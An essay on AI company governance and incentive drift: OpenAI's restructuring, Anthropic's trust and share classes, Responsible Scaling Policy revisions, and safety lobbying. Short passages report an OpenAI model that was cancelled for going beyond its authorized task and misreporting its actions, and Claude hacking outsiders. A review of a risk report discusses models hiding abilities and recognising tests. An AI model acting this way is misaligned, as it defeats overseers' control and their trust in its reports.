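In 2024, OpenAI planned a second restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Those two officials probably did more to preserve the nonprofit's control than any founder or donor. That October, the for-profit company became a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and received about 26% of its shares. The restructuring also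 removed the cap on investors' returns.

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had betrayed its charitable mission by turning it into a business. In May 2026, after a trial, the court dismissed his claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on whether they were right.

The outcome therefore leaves open whether a donor can hold an AI laboratory to its founding promises, but it shows why doing so is difficult in practice. OpenAI changed in steps over eight years, and at each step its leaders could say that the nonprofit was still in charge. A donor has little to sue over at the first step, but may miss the legal deadline by waiting until the change is obvious.

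### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they tried to solve the problem by giving power over the board to people with no financial stake in the company. When Anthropic described this arrangement, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, in 2023, it began by noting that directors have strong reasons to put shareholders first, because shareholders can elect, remove and sue them. Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation, so its directors were allowed to consider the public's interests but weren't accountable to the public.

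The trust has seats for five trustees, who have no financial interest in Anthropic. It holds a special class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some directors. This power would grow in stages, letting the trust elect a majority of the board within four years. Anthropic must also notify the trust before making certain major changes to the company. Anthropic's board chose the first trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their successors.

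Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and included a way to undo it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent, as "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders. The required supermajority would rise over time, and outside analysts later reported that it would reach 85%.

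Skeptics doubted early on that the trust had real power. Anthropic had not published the exact conditions under which investors could overrule it, so outsiders could not tell how secure its power was. Under the trust agreement, the company could also enforce the trust's obligations, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough stock for long enough. It was unclear whether they could use this right to restrain the trustees. If investors can abolish a trust, its trustees may avoid decisions that would make investors want to do so.

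Anthropic rearranged the votes before it listed its shares. In September 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking shareholders to approve a special class of stock for the founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the preliminary prospectus filed in October, sets out the result:

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Share of profits |
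|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and other ordinary shareholders | 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares exist | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires it | Yes |

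Anthropic's trust has had the right to elect four of the company's seven directors since February 2026, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). One of those four seats needs additional approval. The general vote decides the three remaining board seats, so the founders choose them.

Any four of the seven founders can direct the founders' share (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If they can't reach a majority, the share follows the public vote. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders still at the company, while the trust's share has no expiry date (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

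The 85% figure may now be out of date. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Even if the old threshold applied to the new general vote, outside investors could no longer remove the trust by themselves, because together they have 49.9% of it.

The trust is thus better protected against investors than before, but less well protected against the founders. The founders include Anthropic's chief executive and its president, whom the trust might have to overrule to stop a dangerous release, and they could appeal to the employees. At OpenAI, nearly all the employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

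### The trust since the listing

Anthropic's offering closed on November 20, 2026. Investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The trust kept its board majority, so it still has its formal power after the event that seemed most likely to end it.

It is harder to say how well informed the trustees are. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They choose directors and give advice, the directors supervise the executives, and the executives decide how to train and release models. A trustee worried about a particular model has to act through the directors and then the executives, in a field where companies can release a new model every few weeks.

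Whether the trustees would use their power depends on who they are. Of the original five, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remains. Those who left include Christiano and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research organization. Shah's current colleagues are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Bernanke has made unpopular decisions under pressure, and that experience may be as useful as technical knowledge, but the trustees would have to rely on others to tell them that a model was dangerous. There seems to be no public case of the trust acting against the founders' wishes, so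 its willingness to do so is untested.

Business partners could also make a decision hard to carry out. Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic after the offering and Google 13.4%, according to Zinner, but their shares carry no general vote. Some suppliers have contracts that determine when Anthropic can draw on promised financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. Zinner cautions that there is no evidence that a supplier has used these rights to pressure the company. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $900 billion, nearly all on computing and infrastructure, and $70.7 billion of its obligations fall due within a year. If the board withheld a profitable model, the company would still have to pay those bills.

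Anthropic's two largest outside funders own 28% of the company but can't elect any directors. The founders hold most of the general vote through a share for which they gave up no claim on profits. They obtained it in 2026, when investors badly wanted to buy. Open Philanthropy made its bargain with OpenAI in 2017, when its money mattered most, and had nothing left to bargain with once OpenAI could raise billions elsewhere.

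## How do the incentives of safety-minded organizations change over time?

Incentive drift is a gradual change in what brings an organization money and success, which pulls its conduct away from its founding purpose. It can lead a safety-minded organization to behave very differently after ten years, even if the charter, board and founders are the same and everyone involved stays sincere.

### How drift happens

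The incentives of safety-minded AI organizations usually start to change when they need more computing power. Researchers who want to study the most capable models have to train them or depend on somebody who does. Training soon costs more than donors will give, as OpenAI's founders had found by 2017, and the organization then turns to investors.

Investors want a return, so the laboratory has to release models that customers prefer to a rival's. An extra month of safety testing used to take up only the researchers' time, but now it also reduces sales, and a disappointing quarter makes it harder to raise more money.

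Employees receive part of their pay in shares. If a delayed release lowers the company's value by 10%, an engineer with $5 million in shares loses $500,000. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put the deal in doubt. Employees threatened to leave, but many of them also simply wanted Altman back, so it is unclear how much the money mattered.

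Growth also changes who works at the laboratory. Suppose it starts with 100 people who all joined for its mission, then doubles in size every year, and 40% of the new recruits care mainly about the mission. Even if nobody changes their mind, the share of staff who care mainly about the mission falls to 70% after one year, 55% after two and about 48% after three.

When a small research group grows into a large business, its early promises still apply. But whoever decides what an ambiguous promise requires now has to think about customers, suppliers and a payroll. Each reinterpretation may be sensible, but the founding purpose erodes if nearly all of them make things easier for the company.

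### Drift in other fields

Microfinance lenders, which make small loans to poor people, face a similar pressure, because larger loans to better-off customers are cheaper to manage. Mersland and Strøm (2010), in *Microfinance Mission Drift?*, looked for drift in 11 years of data on lenders in many countries, using average loan size as their main measure. Loans had not grown across the industry, and lenders had not shifted toward city customers. But when a lender's costs or average profit rose, its loans tended to get larger. Lenders could therefore resist the pressure partly by becoming more efficient.

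Battilana, Sengul, Pache and colleagues (2015), in *Harnessing Productive Tensions in Hybrid Organizations*, followed French social enterprises that hire long-term unemployed people and prepare them for ordinary jobs. The study covered 2003 to 2007. Enterprises whose founders had stressed the social mission early on were better at achieving it years later, other things being equal. But they were also less productive, which hurt the mission.

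Both studies are observational, but they suggest that organizations face pressure to drift and that drift isn't inevitable. The pressure is probably stronger in AI because AI developers, unlike microfinance lenders, have to multiply their spending every few years to stay relevant.

### Anthropic's early promises

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the popular account that they left because they objected to OpenAI's deal with Microsoft, pointing out that he had helped to commercialize GPT-3 himself. He said the disagreement was about how to build powerful AI, and that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision.

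*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the plan behind Anthropic. The company would build AI carefully, publish its safety methods, and attract good people by behaving responsibly, so that other companies would have to match it. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and argues that it can make the total risk from AI lower than if Anthropic didn't exist.

People still disagree about whether Anthropic promised to stay behind the frontier, the most advanced models of the day. Its *Core Views on AI Safety*, from March 2023, said the company generally didn't publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Anthropic also held back the first version of Claude in 2022 and released it only once the gap to its competitors' public models had narrowed. Neither the publication policy nor the delay rules out building the best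 model in the world.

Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor and an early investor in Anthropic, recalled Amodei telling him in private that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch. Then in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3, which beat GPT-4 on most of the tests for which Anthropic published results.

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic proposed a model ten times as capable as the best available. Anthropic also told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This was only a month after *Core Views*, so at least part of the apparent drift was a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told investors.

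### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published its most important written commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required Anthropic to put stronger safeguards in place if a model reached a dangerous level of ability, such as being able to help someone make a bioweapon. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fall behind.

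Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a record of changes, and Anthropic (2026) also keeps a public list of versions. The main changes are:

| Version | Added | Weakened or removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of three; a wider escape clause |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | A threshold for AI that helps state weapons programs | The promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance |
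| 2.2 (May 2025) | Nothing major | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular Risk Reports; a public list of safety goals; a promise to delay if Anthropic is clearly ahead | The implied promise to pause; a firm commitment to security against states |
| 3.1 to 3.3 (April and May 2026) | Power for Anthropic's trust to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Nothing clearly weakened |

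Anthropic gave a reason for each of these retreats, and most of the reasons are plausible. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late, then doubled the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It stopped requiring its security standard to cover theft by insiders in the same month that it first had to apply the standard to a model. It argued that widespread misuse of the model was the greater danger, and that few employees would be able to steal it.

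The escape clause shows a clearer trend. Williams and Freund note in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. From 2024 it could do so in a far more likely situation, when a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

In February 2026, Anthropic explained why it was restructuring the whole policy (Anthropic, 2026). It said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold, and that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also cited a RAND report's conclusion that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but thought this would defeat the policy's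 purpose.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version of Anthropic's policy but came to see it more positively. They reason that Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it openly, and they prefer the last. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. But they criticize Anthropic for letting people believe that the promise was binding. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

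Most of the commitments Anthropic removed in 2026 would have required it to stop or to prove that a model was safe, while most of those it added require it to publish information. The main exception is a promise to delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. This promise will seldom apply, because by Amodei's own account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

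Anthropic's finances push in the same direction. Investors paid about $94 billion for shares in its November 2026 offering. Even if all of that went to the company, it would cover only about a tenth of the roughly $900 billion Anthropic has committed to spending. Most of the rest will have to come from customers, many of whom will be paying for models Anthropic hasn't trained yet.

### Is it still better to have such a company?

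Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the 2026 version of the policy, argues that only a company with competitive models can reduce risk in some ways. In his interview with Wiblin, he said such a company can make safety measures cheap enough for others to adopt, put pressure on rivals by winning recruits through its good reputation, and tell the world how the most advanced models behave. He compared this with campaigns for cage-free eggs, where advocates made more progress by asking companies for affordable changes than by seeking new laws.

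Karnofsky thinks many AI companies don't believe in the risks, or don't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He rejects the idea that they would all like to slow down and that only competition prevents it. He expects that AI progress would slow only slightly if everyone who shared his worries left the industry. He said Anthropic was managing to be both competitive and careful, but that "this may not last".

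Some evidence suggests that other companies copy Anthropic. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months of the first Responsible Scaling Policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have done so. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and finds that those companies then take an interest in that practice. But copying can also spread weaker rules. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's 2026 changes as an excuse to drop their own commitments without publishing more in return.

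Critics answer that Anthropic added another strong competitor to a race its founders feared, and gave idealistic engineers a respectable reason to work on more powerful models. Karnofsky agrees that some people work on capabilities because they care about safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The plan also depends on the character of a few leaders, which outsiders can't easily judge, and even leaders with good character may act differently as their incentives change over several years.

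Employees at the leading companies don't fully share Karnofsky's view of the competition. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them said that every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to help develop ways to slow everyone down. That sounds more like the coordination problem Karnofsky rejects, although most employees don't set company strategy. The statement also counts against a simple theory of drift, since many signatories presumably own shares, though a slowdown across all companies would cost them less than one at their employer alone.

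### Delays in 2026

In the fall of 2026, two companies gave up a commercial advantage for safety, which would rarely happen if drift were the whole explanation.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. The model was expected to be much better at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, the company canceled the release because the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it reported its actions accurately (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

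The cancellation shows that an alignment test can still stop a release at a large company. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back, because customers don't want a model that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. Canceling a dangerous model that customers wanted would have been a harder test of the company.

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that spending more on safety was no longer enough and that companies had to improve their models more slowly. On November 30, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier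 to projects that included alignment.

Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, of how much this would delay the arrival of dangerous capabilities. The group's model gives a median delay of only two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The estimate is small partly because Anthropic's other research continued.

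The group was more impressed by another of Anthropic's promises, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Anthropic calls this an experiment. The group expects the wait to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period when AI is taking over that research. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model and found that the wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delay can exceed 14 days because the wait applies to every new model.

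The figure of two or three days measures how much safer the delay makes the world. The evidence about drift is how much Anthropic gives up by delaying, and six weeks is a long time when competitors are only a few months behind. It is hard for outsiders to judge how much the company is really giving up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post about the announcement (2026) asked whether the delay might be safety-washing, in which a company makes ordinary work look like a safety measure. Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and been ready to spend a few weeks refining them anyway. Another commenter replied that somebody inside would probably expose a fake pause. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) points out that the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Anthropic already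 had the investors' money by then, but a delay could still hurt its share price.

### Groups that depend on the laboratories

Drift can also affect the people who check the companies' work. An outside evaluator needs access to a model, preferably before its release, and the company usually decides who gets access. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report risks losing access to the next model, even if nobody threatens this. Amodei has proposed a law that would require companies to give evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which would remove much of this pressure.

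Money creates the same problem. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch didn't disclose until around that day that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known.

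OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, though Epoch kept some back for testing and had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, said that Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that it should have negotiated harder for openness. The public version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so the gap between the two scores doesn't show that OpenAI cheated. But for weeks, readers had treated FrontierMath as independent of OpenAI, whose model did best on it.

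Employees are another source of information that a company can cut off. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

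The Associated Press reported that month in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared OpenAI's statements about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

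A company can have good reasons to protect confidential information, and these accounts alone don't establish who is right. Even if OpenAI was right, the firings could make evaluators' work harder. Other employees may not know exactly what the three shared, so their safest course is to tell evaluators less.

### Early signs of drift

Outsiders can't observe an organization's motives, but they can look for changes like these:

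- Its leaders make important promises only in conversation, as Anthropic's apparently did about the frontier.
- It relaxes a rule just before the rule would become expensive, or just after missing a requirement.
- The exceptions to its rules get wider from one version to the next.
- It replaces promises to stop with promises to publish.
- It takes on bills that it can pay only by releasing new models on time.
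- It accepts money from a company it studies and agrees not to disclose the source.
- Safety staff leave or lose their jobs after disagreements with management, or become less willing to talk to outsiders.

Anyone can track changes to the rules and exceptions by saving each version of a policy and comparing it with the next. Anthropic makes this easy by publishing its old policies, several with the changes marked. A company that has never made a specific promise can't visibly weaken one, so counting weakened promises would make it look steadier than Anthropic. Outsiders should also check how much each company originally promised and whether it has ever given up revenue to keep its word.

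## When does safety advocacy end up serving AI companies?

An AI company can profit from safety advocacy whether or not its leaders believe in the danger. If advocates win strict rules that cost newcomers relatively more than established companies, the largest developers face less competition, an effect known as a regulatory moat. Advocacy that wins only reassuring promises may lead the public to relax while the companies carry on as before, which critics call safety-washing. Because a moat needs binding rules and safety-washing works best without them, evidence for one is often evidence against the other.

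### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who was then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained why businesses sometimes want regulation. His example was laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobby for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, also support them because they shut down legal competitors for a day. Regulators are content because a blanket ban is easy to administer.

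Yandle spent part of the 1970s reviewing proposed federal regulations, and expected to teach regulators some economics. To his surprise, industry representatives didn't always oppose the costly rules, and some were afraid he would get rid of them. He thought industry support for such rules was very old. In the thirteenth century, London's weavers got a provision into Magna Carta requiring all cloth woven in the realm to match the London standard.

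The Baptists in this model are sincere and need no contact with the bootleggers. They give a public reason for the rule, while the bootleggers add political support that moral arguments alone might not attract. Years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "crude", though by then others had used it to explain subjects as different as antitrust law and the North American Free Trade Agreement. The theory doesn't show that a rule is bad, since Sunday closing may reduce drinking even if bootleggers profit from it.

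In AI, the most common worry is the fixed cost of compliance. Suppose a rule makes every developer spend $5 million a year on audits and paperwork.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10 billion | $50 million |
| Yearly profit before the rule | $4 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of the rule as a share of sales | 0.05% | 10% |

The small company now loses $1 million a year and closes. If all its customers move to the large company, which keeps 40 cents of every dollar of sales as profit, the large company gains:

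(0.4 × $50 million) − $5 million = $15 million a year

If the rule exempts companies with sales below $500 million, the small company stays in business and the large one pays $5 million. So whether a safety rule protects large companies from competition depends heavily on which companies it covers.

### The licensing dispute of 2023

In May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability. He said the rules should leave room for small companies and open-source developers, who release models that anyone can download and modify.

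Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research group Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* that October that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. He said lobbyists were using this fear to argue for laws that would badly damage open-source developers. He considered burdensome licensing a bad idea that would not make AI safer. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei by name of trying to capture the regulation of their industry.

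People who campaign against a safety rule can also stand to profit from the outcome. Among the accusers, LeCun worked for a company that was giving away its models to compete with companies that sold theirs, and Ng invests in AI startups.

There are general reasons to take the accusation seriously. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), regulatory capture is more likely in an industry where technology changes quickly, companies know far more than officials, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise turn to experts, many of whom work for the companies.

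*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central government regulator for AI, but concedes that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for new regulatory moats in recent decades. They have more often turned existing rules to their advantage. Its greater concern is that other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, could press a central regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

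### What the companies lobbied for

In June 2023, soon after Altman's testimony, *Time* reported that OpenAI had taken a different position in private, lobbying the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act.

California's SB 1047 was a clearer test in 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan and be able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued that the federal government should make such rules and that the bill could drive talent out of California. Anthropic asked legislators to remove most of the enforcement that could happen before a disaster. After they amended the bill, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but said it wasn't certain.

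Ng also opposed SB 1047, as did most of the large companies. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought that rules for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

The companies' opposition to SB 1047 doesn't completely refute Ng. Because of its $100 million threshold, the bill would have cost large developers money without burdening most of their smaller rivals, so a company that wanted protection from competition had no reason to support it. But this also means that safety advocates, who were supposedly serving the large companies, had asked for a law that would have given those companies little protection.

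The industry was more divided in 2025 over SB 53, a milder California law that relies mostly on transparency. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI didn't, and asked Newsom to let companies satisfy the state by complying with federal or European arrangements. Technology trade associations opposed it. Newsom signed it that September. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a reply to critics in which Amodei says that Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 when AI regulation was politically unpopular, and that it had argued for a stronger version.

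Most campaign money has gone toward resisting state regulation. Leading the Future, a political committee that started in August 2025, raised about $125 million that year. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and, in a personal capacity, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The committee wants a single national framework in place of separate state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the state's RAISE Act. Meta created its own political committees. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

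Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on US AI policy about what regulatory capture would look like for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. The channel of influence they mentioned most often was agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems and solutions officials consider (15 of 17 interviews), followed by direct advocacy (13) and influence over academic research (10). These are opinions and don't show how much influence the companies had, but the experts' concerns match the lobbying record since then much better than the moat theory does.

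Export controls fit Yandle's model better than any of these laws. Limits on selling advanced chips to China appeal to people who worry about military uses of AI or an uncontrolled race, and they also hold back American companies' Chinese competitors. Amodei lists Anthropic's support for them among safety measures that were commercially costly, along with its refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies. Refusing customers clearly costs money, but supporting export controls may bring some back. Amodei half acknowledges this when he says that a critic could suggest an ulterior motive for everything on his list.

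### Whom the laws burden

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main duties apply to frontier model developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The fine for a first violation is up to $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. California's SB 53 uses the same revenue threshold for its main duties and gives developers 15 days to report most incidents. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

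A startup with $50 million in sales therefore avoids most of the cost. A company that passes $500 million takes on new duties, but even a $5 million compliance bill would be only 1% of its revenue. If anything, the laws' weakness is that they favor some new companies over established ones, because a threshold based on revenue can exempt a rich laboratory from the strictest rules. Ilya Sutskever's company Safe Superintelligence, for example, reached a valuation of $32 billion in 2025 without a product to sell.

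Federal legislators used similar tiers at first. The original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would have based developers' duties on their size, and one sponsor said it focused only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*). It would also have replaced many state laws with uniform national standards. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version, from November, sets minimum federal standards that states can exceed (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

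*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals in Congress as of early December. None is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The last row of the table shows a draft that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers and that *Politico* published in October.

| Proposal | Who checks the models | Power to stop a release | Stronger state laws |
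|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | The government can block a dangerous model | Remain |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Every advanced model needs approval first | Remain |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary can block a model | Remain |
| Anthropic's draft | Outside evaluators who certify themselves | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court | Give way, if they govern frontier AI |

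The MONITOR Act comes closest to the licensing that Ng attacked in 2023. Approval takes time as well as money, and waiting is harder for a newcomer. A small developer that spends $10 million a month and has nothing else to sell loses $30 million during a three-month review, while a large one keeps selling its current model. Large companies would gain little advantage if the law covered only the few companies at the frontier and the regulator worked quickly. According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would in effect formalize how the Trump administration already handles new models, so some of this burden exists without it.

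The SAFE AI Act could also protect the leading AI companies, because it would let the government require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how much they spend on inputs such as computing. If every company had to grow at the same rate, whoever was ahead would stay ahead. A regulator could avoid this by limiting only the most advanced developers, though those developers would object that the limits unfairly helped weaker rivals catch up.

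Anthropic's draft is better evidence of the weak regulation that Wei's experts feared. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft a case of business interests winning out over safety. Under the draft, a court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft doesn't require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also prevent states from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so a dangerous model might become harder to stop than it is today.

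The draft's rules for evaluators could also weaken oversight. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organization, expects that if evaluators need no license, they will compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". The concern also applies outside the draft, because the White House has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31, 2026.

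Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the original FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI systems that escape their controls. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the language overriding state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. But legislators could easily have trusted the draft more than a similar one from a company without Anthropic's reputation for safety. Advocates who help build that reputation also increase the company's influence when it proposes weak rules.

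### Safety-washing

Safety-washing increases risk when the reassurance leads legislators, customers or employees to stop pressing for real changes.

Some critics think the entire debate about extinction serves AI companies. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects the complaints of researchers who study existing harms such as discrimination by software. These researchers argue that talk of extinction distracts regulators and funders from present harms and helps the companies that cause them recruit staff. Bristow and colleagues call the split between these researchers and people worried about extinction a caricature, since both groups support many of the same policies and doubt that technology companies take ethics seriously. In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue more narrowly that companies can use safety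 practices such as evaluations to steer officials toward voluntary standards the industry controls.

Safety claims can mislead even when the measurements behind them are accurate. For example, a company may present a higher benchmark score as safety progress when it mostly reflects a more capable model. Statements about incidents are easier to check. Calvin criticized Anthropic for a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter said these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Anthropic later walked back that statement, and Amodei accepts that the company could have handled it better.

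Calvin also objected that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", written to supplement its Responsible Scaling Policy, had no binding provisions on how the company uses models internally. Amodei defends this as necessary flexibility. The dispute illustrates a problem with laws that make companies follow their own published rules. The more a company promises in the legally binding document, the more it can be punished for.

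Amodei answers the charge that Anthropic's commitment to safety is only talk by citing measures that cost the company money, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay in releasing its Mythos model. Mowshowitz agrees that these were expensive, but thinks circumstances forced Anthropic to take several of them. A company under commercial pressure can take good safety measures and still make misleading statements, so the measures don't settle whether a particular statement is misleading.

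### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is far more detailed than an ordinary reassurance. It divides the case that misaligned models pose little danger into eight claims. One is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Another is that severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behavior in every context is "very unlikely". In a section on limitations, Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

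METR, the evaluation group, published its assessment of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. That reason for confidence will disappear as the models improve. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

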